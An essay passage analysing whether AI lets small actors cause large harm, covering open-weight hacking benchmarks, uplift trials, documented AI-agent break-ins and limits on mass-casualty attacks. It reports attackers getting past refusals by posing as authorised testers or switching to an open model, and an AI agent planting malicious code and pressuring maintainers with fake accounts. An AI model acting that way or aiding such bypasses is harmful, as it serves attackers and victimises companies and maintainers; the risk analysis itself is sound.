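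Some expert work has become cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so an attacker would have only a short time to use the exploits.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a different index and got a similar result. The lag in general capability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

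A gap of a few months between AI models can mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which compared a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with the leading American ones. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing through 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so through none.

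Moonshot's next model then greatly narrowed the gap with closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the new model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. Two closed models had made unusually large advances in the spring, and it was unclear whether open-weight models could repeat them, but they did so in only about half a year.

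### Rented models and downloaded ones

When people rent a model, their requests go to the company's computers. The company can train the model to refuse, scan requests with other software, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses nearly all of these options, and it can't regain them later because other people will still have copies. Anyone with the weights can run a private copy that nobody monitors, and can often undo the training that makes the model refuse.

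The controls on rented models are far from perfect. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested ten models and found that they rarely refused when a harmful task was split into harmless-looking steps, even though the same models recognised the danger in a separate evaluation. But the researchers split the tasks themselves and had experts check the steps, which a real novice may not know. Refusals are therefore probably better at limiting what novices can do than at stopping experts. A company that monitors an account over time may also notice a pattern that no single request would reveal.

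Those controls protect people only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability, so a five-month lag would give defenders about five months.

### What novices gained in trials

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the best alternative, such as web search. Measuring it requires testing people as well as models, so there are few good studies.

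Che and colleagues gave 38 novices eight simple hacking tasks, with either code written by mid-2025 models or only the internet for help. Over 101 attempts, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, found an effect in the same direction, but its result was also consistent with no effect.

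The largest trial had a less clear result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who varied in skill, attempted three complete attack chains, and half of them could use leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI.

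Most of those differences were not statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect. Suppose a trial compares two groups of 40 novices, and 30% of one group and 48% of the other succeed. The margin of error on that 18-point difference is about 21 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or very large. A trial that divides 157 people by skill and by access to AI can reliably detect only big effects.

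In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most at the start of a chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic skill and motivation to keep going. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down.

The models in the trial were already out of date when it was published in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that anyone can install, using Anthropic's models from early 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. People using a chatbot in the original trial had spent up to eight hours on the harder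 challenges and mostly failed.

The re-test had no novice participants and no comparison group, so it wasn't a trial. A real beginner might struggle to install the agent or recognise a wrong result. But once a model can do the whole task, uplift depends much less on a person's ability to use its advice, which was the obstacle for most of RAND's participants.

Evidence is thinner on whether AI makes the most skilled attackers more capable. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 73% of 120 teams using AI finished at least one challenge, against 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest, reporting large productivity gains for experienced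 teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The two articles seem to use different measures. Teams were also not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have been keener or better prepared.

### AI working alone

Models now do well enough without human help that most recent measurements test them alone. The news site DIGIT reported AISI's finding that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks (roughly one to three years of experience) rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

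AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a separate study by Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, or about a fourfold increase per year.

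At AISI's rate, a model four to seven months behind the leaders can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the leading models can handle. This lag is a real but temporary handicap for anyone who relies on open-weight models.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and experts attempted just over a third of the tasks, so the completion times for the rest are estimates. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure their abilities properly.

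AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven earlier models, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. Attackers with more money can therefore get further, but a full-length run cost only about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

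AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a December 2026 result on a harder range, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with its fastest run taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78% (0.78¹² is 5%), which would still be more than enough for a criminal.

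GPT-5.6 Sol's failures illustrate the limit on scale. A weaker model that can't get through a network at all gains nothing from trying again.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so members of the public who rent GPT-6.2 Astra could not expect the same help. According to Thesis9, a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a similarly capable model in the first half of 2027.

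### What the tests leave out

No security team was watching during the Zero Energy runs. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for setting off alarms. An agent can try one thing after another without hiding its activity, which would get it removed from a well-run company's network. The tests mostly measure whether an attack is possible, and leave out the many chances a real defender has to notice the intruder.

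AI attackers succeed much less often when the target is actively defended. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used AI agents to defend simulated networks by fixing weaknesses, watching for intruders and responding during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario, and in several set-ups the defenders stopped every attack. Both sides used similar models, so the results are a fair guide to targets whose defences have kept up with attackers' tools, but not to companies that don't monitor their security alerts.

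Tests also leave out the risk of being caught. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 1% chance of leading to the attacker's arrest (both figures invented). Over 100 attempts, the attacker can expect two successes, but the chance that at least one attempt leads to arrest is about 63%. A benchmark would record the two successes and no penalty for the 98 failures. This omission matters most for attacks that involve many attempts, because each attempt leaves more evidence. It matters much less for criminals whose own government tolerates them.

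In another respect, the tests may make crime look harder than it is. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that real attacks are much simpler than most hacking challenges, because criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old. A criminal doing that kind of work can use a model that can't solve Zero Energy, as long as it is cheap, complies with his requests and can keep working through a list like the one the Uber hackers left unfinished.

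## Attacks carried out with AI so far

### The amateur who breached 14 companies

An amateur broke into at least 14 companies in 2026 by giving coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude looked for exposed services, found vulnerabilities, wrote the exploits and copied out data and passwords. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how researchers at the security firm OALABS reconstructed the break-ins from more than 1,000 recorded sessions with Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI.

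OALABS had the recordings because the attacker was careless. He ran the agents on somebody else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded his whole working folder and passed it on. The attacker had also asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. Later he confirmed his home IP address to the agent while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

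The hacker doesn't seem to have made any money. Claude estimated the value of each victim's data, and he eventually got it to suggest ways to profit, such as extortion and selling the data. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. OALABS found no evidence that he sold the data or extorted anyone, as TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* also reports. The logs can't rule out that he did. It looks as if the agents made up for his lack of skill at breaking in, but not at making money or staying hidden.

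Refusals barely slowed him down. Claude flagged a policy violation nine times in all those sessions and Codex once, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data. He usually got around the refusals by claiming to be an authorised tester or a researcher. Thousands of real testers describe their work in the same words, and OALABS thinks stricter refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to a less restrictive model.

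When an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after a closed model refused to help, according to Forlini (2026) in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*.

### Fifty dollars a break-in

In the autumn, a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the break-ins as they happened. He had been searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents, and found about two dozen that people were using maliciously.

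The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Starting on 25 September, the agents attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and by mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites. Fagerland estimates that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI processing from DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters story.

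That is about $4 per site. Roughly one attempt in 12 worked, so each success cost about $50, not counting the hacker's own time. In the earlier invented example of a criminal with an AI agent, each success cost $2,500, or 50 times as much.

Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them would add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents did that work, along with all the failed attempts, in about three weeks. Some of it was complex. In one case, the agents found no flaws in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel, and spent hours working out how to trick its server into running their commands. Fagerland, who has almost 30 years' experience, said he was impressed.

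Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor ran for it. Companies have a reason to play down a breach, but reaching a product support site is also very different from reaching the systems that run a factory. The attacker's costs are unusually well documented, but the loss is unknown, so nobody can calculate the ratio of loss to cost.

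Other attackers did take valuable data. One of the Cairn users Fagerland watched stole a large number of credit card details, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security described agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records. A month earlier the firm had found Russian-speaking extortionists using Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations.

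Fagerland and OALABS could observe these attackers because the attackers left their tools or logs where others could find them. The two cases may understate what one person can do with AI, because they don't include more careful attackers, who are probably also better at making money from a break-in.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how attackers use an AI model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and company investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

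Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to prepare attacks by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", or moving from one machine to others inside a network.

The second figure matters more for large targets, because an intruder usually has to get well beyond the first machine to shut down a retailer or a transport operator. In the year to March 2026, few of the attackers Anthropic caught were using Claude to get beyond the first machine.

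Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. Someone who writes working malware but never uses it still gets a substantial score. They say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

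The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two halves, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points, so the 23-point rise needs another explanation. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may be part of the explanation. Claude also improved during the year, which would raise the part of the score that measures the model's contribution even if the attackers' aims stayed the same.

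Requests for help searching for valid accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered became 8.9% more common, while requests for help with phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords, fell by 8.6%. But Guru and colleagues also found that the most popular techniques hardly changed. Attackers were probably using Claude for somewhat more dangerous work by the end of the period, but a near doubling of the share in a company's own risk categories doesn't mean the danger nearly doubled.

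### Sixteen techniques against twenty

The least skilled attackers in Anthropic's study used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Guru and colleagues point out that five years ago, an attacker who used 16 might have looked like a well-funded, experienced team.

This result bears on Pinker's point that few would-be attackers have the skill. Beginners with a free hacking tool still had to know when to use it and what to do when it failed. If an AI model can now take them through most of the techniques an expert would use, lack of skill rules out far fewer people, and the number of capable attackers depends more on how many people want to attack.

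The 16 and 20 are weaker evidence than they look that beginners are nearly as dangerous as experts. They count the techniques people used the model for, whether or not those techniques worked. In the same study, the attacker with the highest risk score used 30 techniques, while several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Since the number of techniques doesn't identify the most dangerous attacker, similar counts can't establish that two groups are similarly dangerous.

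The choice of accounts probably matters as well. A beginner who gave up after two clumsy requests would have left too little detail to analyse, so the unskilled people in the study are likely to be the persistent ones.

Guru and colleagues also found, without relying on a count of techniques, that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation. But the rest of the score partly measures how much the model contributed, and a model can contribute more to someone who can do little alone. This would weaken the correlation even if experts still did far more harm.

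Researchers at the security group Cisco Talos studied logs that attackers had left exposed and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what he can achieve with AI. Experts built impressive systems, including pipelines for finding zero-days. Beginners could make malicious programs that worked to some extent, but struggled to improve or repair them.

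Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a man who understood little of the code AI wrote for him. He wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model built the basic tool, but its replies began to express suspicion as he asked for repairs, and he had to keep arguing with it. A second, French-speaking attacker used AI to turn published research on a serious flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that he scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 systems. Talos judged him a mediocre programmer but a more competent intruder, so he isn't a clear example of a beginner succeeding either.

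Both sets of findings could be right, because AI can let beginners attempt most of an attack while experts still get much more out of it. The asymmetry argument requires only that beginners become good enough to do serious damage, even if they never catch up with experts, and neither Anthropic nor Talos measured that. Agents are also improving quickly. The man with the televisions had to keep asking for repairs, while the Cairn user, whose skill nobody has established, wrote a few lines and let the agents do the rest.

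### Counting the reports

The security writer Daniel Miessler built a website, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used or may have used AI. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 incidents: five from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026.

The site grades 146 of the incidents as confirmed, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI and had evidence such as recovered prompts. It grades another 110 as strong, usually because a credible security firm inferred the use of AI from the code. The other 33 are only suspected. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers, so independent confirmation is rarer than readers might assume from the grades.

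AI only assisted a person in 197 of the incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. All 92 incidents in the last two groups date from 2025 or 2026. They make up 16% of the incidents in 2025 and 45% of those so far in 2026. This large increase fits the evidence from tests of AI agents, but it may also partly reflect which incidents get reported, because an attack by an autonomous agent is more newsworthy than one in which a criminal got minor help from a chatbot.

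Many of the 289 incidents aren't evidence about small actors breaking into large targets. They include attacks by state hacking groups, romance scams that used fake pictures, and failed attempts to imitate a chief executive's voice. Miessler admits that the site has missed some incidents and got others wrong (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026).

The true number of attacks with AI is almost certainly far higher than 289. Ransomware gangs alone name thousands of victims a year, and victims usually have no way to tell whether an intruder's commands came from a person or a model. The yearly totals can't give a growth rate for AI-assisted attacks, because the totals would also rise if investigators got better at recognising AI or journalists became more interested in it.

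Miessler's second site, which tracks free programs for running AI agents in attacks, is more informative about the cost premise. He lists 154 of these programs and has found 14 of them in real attacks by 26 groups. Cairn's developer said in a post that he had not designed it for hacking, but with such programs available, an attacker no longer has to build the software that lets a model plan and carry out a long attack.

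### Large actors use the same tools

The attacker with the highest risk score in Anthropic's study was a state-sponsored group. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the group had used Claude Code to spy on targets around the world. AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), and people stepped in at only a few important moments. The group breached government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries.

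Guru and colleagues think the campaign stood out because of the system the attackers built around the model. The attackers connected Claude Code to free security-testing tools, so it could run the tools itself, examine the results and decide what to do next. A state-sponsored group was among the first known attackers to use AI in this way, and small actors took it up later. Pilz and colleagues would expect new AI capabilities in general to spread in that order, though the delay here was short. By the following September, Anthropic was reporting the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated.

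In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that he broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. He took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. He then built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people linked to the political movement he opposed. Exposing thousands of people's politics does serious harm that estimates of financial loss barely reflect.

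The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI service at the key owner's expense. The amateur with 14 victims had also taken over other people's copies of Claude. An attacker with stolen keys pays nothing for the model, so an attack can cost less than the $5,000 Cairn campaign. His activity also appears to come from an innocent customer.

The cases in Anthropic's report don't support its conclusion that what separates states from smaller attackers is "no longer sophistication but intent". A Russian espionage group in the report compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach particular guests. It had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, and its agents rebuilt the malware whenever security software detected it. The activist did remarkably well for one person, but he was mostly breaking into websites. AI has made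 both more capable, but the state still has better tools, clearer priorities and people to make use of what it steals.

Small actors can become more dangerous without gaining on any state, because the companies and services they attack don't get safer when foreign spies get better at spying. But some of the growth in AI-assisted attacks has little to do with small actors, and some of it doesn't involve an attacker at all. In July 2026, a Claude Mythos 5 agent being tested by the AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project, then used fake accounts to pressure the volunteers who ran it. They refused, according to Lake (2026) in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*. Rees would have classed this incident as error.

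### What the companies can see

AI companies such as Anthropic have no record of what people do with other companies' models or with private copies of open-weight models. As open-weight models improve, more attackers can leave the monitored services, and careful attackers have the most reason to do so. Figures from banned accounts could then make AI-assisted crime look less skilled than it is, or even make it appear to be declining when it isn't.

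Anthropic also designed the risk score, applied it and decided which cases to publish. It says its September report covers notable cases, not typical misuse. The company has mixed incentives, because accounts of dangerous misuse support its calls for caution about open-weight models but embarrass it when the misused model is Claude. Outsiders can't check the 832 accounts. The evidence for the two break-in sprees is better in this respect, because OALABS and NorForge had no connection to the AI companies and Reuters reviewed the Cairn records itself.

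The basic facts of some incidents are disputed, and other incidents did no damage. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes a hacker who used Claude to steal sensitive government data, but the authorities denied it. According to OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), a criminal group used AI to find a zero-day in a popular administration tool and write an exploit for it, but Google stopped the group before it carried out a planned mass attack. That case is good evidence of capability, but in a list of incidents it counts the same as a successful theft.

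### No known loss near the worst ones

No break-in by a small actor using AI has a published loss close to those from the worst earlier break-ins. The attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op cost at least £270 million, or about $360 million. The $4 million that the amateur in Addis Ababa tried to steal is about 1% of that. Another criminal in Anthropic's September report stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. In October an attacker's AI agent broke into the accounts of 1.4% of users of OpenCode, a coding platform, and spent their money. Forlini reports that some lost as much as $1,700.

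Fraud has produced larger sums. The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals used AI to impersonate its executives on a video call with an employee in Hong Kong. Miessler lists the case, but the criminals tricked a person and didn't have to break into anything. Even that loss is less than a tenth of what the attacks on the two retailers cost.

Many AI-assisted attacks are only weeks old, so it is too early to conclude that none has matched the earlier losses. Lake's survey of October's incidents includes a major case in which a hacker used an AI tool called ARTEX, and several well-publicised attacks in Japan and South Korea are just as recent.

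Some of the year's biggest data thefts may also have involved AI, but nobody has worked out the cost. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group tied to many of those thefts, using Claude to take data from thousands of organisations through one software supplier. Another suspected affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These attackers were already experienced before they used AI, and nobody knows how much they would have managed without it.

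Anthropic explains the pattern by saying that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff "largely unchanged". The ratio of loss to cost can therefore rise enormously without the loss growing. A hundred break-ins at $50 each are a new and serious problem for the owners of a hundred websites, but stopping a national retailer for six weeks requires more than access to its product support page. Anthropic also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it found.

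## From damaged computers to mass casualties

Stopping a national retailer for six weeks is still far from killing a million people. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disable something physical that people need to stay alive, such as electricity, water or medical care. It would have to stay disabled for weeks or months, because most people can manage without it for a day or two. The backups would have to fail as well, including generators, manual controls and help from places the attack didn't reach.

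Attackers can cause physical damage through a computer, although none of the following three examples was the work of a small actor. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, and in a 2007 test engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending it commands over a network. In 2017, malware called Triton got into the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, a backup system meant to shut the plant down before a fire or an explosion. The malware accidentally triggered a safe shutdown, and nobody died. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute for the attack.

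### Hospitals and blackouts

Hospitals are the most likely place for a cyberattack to kill people, and the best evidence comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

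Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital was "still a really unlikely event". In 2023 the three economists put the death rate among Medicare patients in hospital at about 3 in 100 normally and about 4 in 100 during an attack. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The WannaCry study found no rise in mortality, but it covered a single week, while the American economists could pool many attacks, so the two results don't really conflict.

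About 550,000 people are in American hospitals on an ordinary day. If ransomware hit every hospital at once and one more patient in every 100 died, there would be about 5,500 more deaths, nearly twice the toll of 11 September 2001 but far below a catastrophe. The estimate may be too high, because younger patients are less likely to die than Medicare patients. It may also be too low, because in real attacks ambulances can go to unaffected hospitals, and there would be none if every hospital were hit. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a study of a month-long attack on four hospitals, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat.

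Nobody has confirmed any deaths from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, after which engineers restored power partly by driving to substations and closing switches by hand. Ordinary blackouts are a better guide to what a longer attack might do. A software fault in an alarm system helped cause the August 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Environmental health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, where it lasted roughly a day.

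Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some homes had no power for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 additional deaths by the following February, or about one person in 1,100. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. The storm also wrecked roads, houses and water supplies, so a blackout alone might kill fewer people. But Puerto Rico could get fuel and repair crews from the mainland, and enough help would be much harder to get in a nationwide blackout.

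A blackout might therefore cause a catastrophe if it covered a continent and lasted many months. To cause such a blackout, an attacker would probably have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, at a great many sites, and much of the work would need the kind of research that made Stuxnet so expensive. No state, let alone a small actor, has come close to this with a cyberattack.

### Kelly's limit and Deudney's ratio

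Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, believes there is a much more general limit on what small actors can do. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 blog post on The Technium that he later updated for AI, he proposes that "the power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time". Weapons experts told him that one person could kill several hundred people at most. The figure was much the same for old methods, such as setting fires or sinking a boat, as for machine guns and drones.

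Kelly thinks the pattern may hold for teams too. The 19 hijackers of 11 September killed about 3,000 people, or about 150 per hijacker, and fewer per person if one also counts those who planned and supported the attack. He thinks this is because killing more people at once takes more cooperation, and the more people a plot needs, the more resistance it meets.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects the opposite, and uses the word "omniviolence" for what could happen as it takes fewer and fewer people to kill a given number. Phil Torres's essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019) illustrates the idea with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people program and launch ten million tiny armed drones against New York. If one in ten drones kills someone, the three attackers cause a million deaths.

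So far, Kelly has been much closer to the truth about small actors. The attacks of 11 September are still the deadliest terrorist attack on record, even though drones and computing power have become cheap in the 25 years since. The October 2023 attack on Israel killed about 1,200 people, but it involved thousands of attackers. Lone killers have killed hundreds of people at most. In one of the worst recent cases, the Germanwings co-pilot crashed his airliner in 2015 and killed the 149 other people on board. Russell's scenario is also more expensive than it seems. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, ten million drones would cost $500 million, far beyond a small actor's budget.

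But Kelly's way of counting favours his theory. For Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he divides the deaths among the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, which gives fewer than ten each, but for 11 September he leaves out the thousands who designed and built the airliners. If we count only those who carried out the attack, the 12 men on the plane that bombed Hiroshima killed between about 6,000 and 12,000 people each, based on the usual estimates of 70,000 to 140,000 deaths. The number of people who made a weapon limits its misuse only while an attacker needs their cooperation, and he doesn't need it if he can buy, steal or download the finished product.

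Kelly accepts that AI might one day replace the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would need, but replies that society could use the same AI to identify and block the villain. His limit on the harm one person can do therefore depends on society using AI in this way, and organisations like Equifax have been slow to use even the defences they already had.

### Weapons that copy themselves

Kelly's pattern should hold as long as killing more people takes more effort. It would not hold for weapons that copy themselves, which Joy feared most. If a disease spreads from person to person, the attacker has to infect only a few people, and the number of deaths no longer depends on the number of attackers.

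Computer worms and pathogens both copy themselves, but owners can wipe and restore infected machines, while a disease can kill millions of people, as influenza did in 1918. Many virologists think the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed perhaps 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus was nearly identical to one from the 1950s. If they are right, the cause was a large institution's error rather than a small actor's attack, but the pandemic still shows that one release can spread around the world.

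The severity premise is therefore much easier to defend for biology than for software. But the other premises are hard to defend for biology, because nobody has shown that a biological weapon that could kill a million people is cheap or within a small actor's reach.

### Why biology is harder than software

Writing malware takes little more than a computer. Laboratory work takes equipment, a steady supply of materials and somewhere to work unnoticed, and some suppliers check what their customers order. Much of this has become cheaper, but a laboratory can't be copied the way malware can.

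The work also depends on tacit knowledge, though people disagree about how much protection that gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, argues that people rely too heavily on this protection. It says a beginner can learn routine laboratory skills in weeks or months but needs years to develop the judgement to diagnose an undocumented failure. It also points out that American students earned about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. If the paper is right, many people already have the routine skills, and what is scarce is expert judgement, which AI might be able to supply.

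Testing is probably the biggest difference between software and biology. A hacker can try an exploit on his own copy of a program hundreds of times and learn within seconds whether it works. Someone who makes a disease can't be sure that it will spread among people until it does. Kelly asks how anyone could test a disease alone without killing himself or his family. One of AI's main advantages in hacking, the ability to make a huge number of attempts with little effort, is therefore weaker in biology.

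Malware reaches its target over a network. A poison, or a disease that doesn't spread from person to person, has to reach each victim separately, which is hard to do on a large scale. A contagious disease spreads on its own, so delivery is easiest for the weapons that could kill the most people, although the attacker can't control who dies.

Defenders are also much slower in biology. Slammer spread in minutes, but owners could remove it by restarting the machine and installing an existing patch. A disease takes weeks or months to spread, which gives people time to keep apart and wash their hands, but developing a vaccine usually takes longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. That was very fast for a vaccine, but by then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people.

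### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had far better resources than any small actor, including thousands of members, trained scientists, its own laboratories and many millions of dollars. It tried several times to kill people with biological weapons but apparently harmed nobody. Its best-known chemical attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 14 people, one of whom died 25 years later, and injured thousands.

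These failures are good evidence that money and some scientific training weren't enough in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about today. Aum preferred loyal members to outside specialists, and its secrecy made it hard to ask anyone for advice. An AI model that gives private advice could reduce that handicap, though it could help less with getting materials, gaining practice and finding a way to reach the victims.

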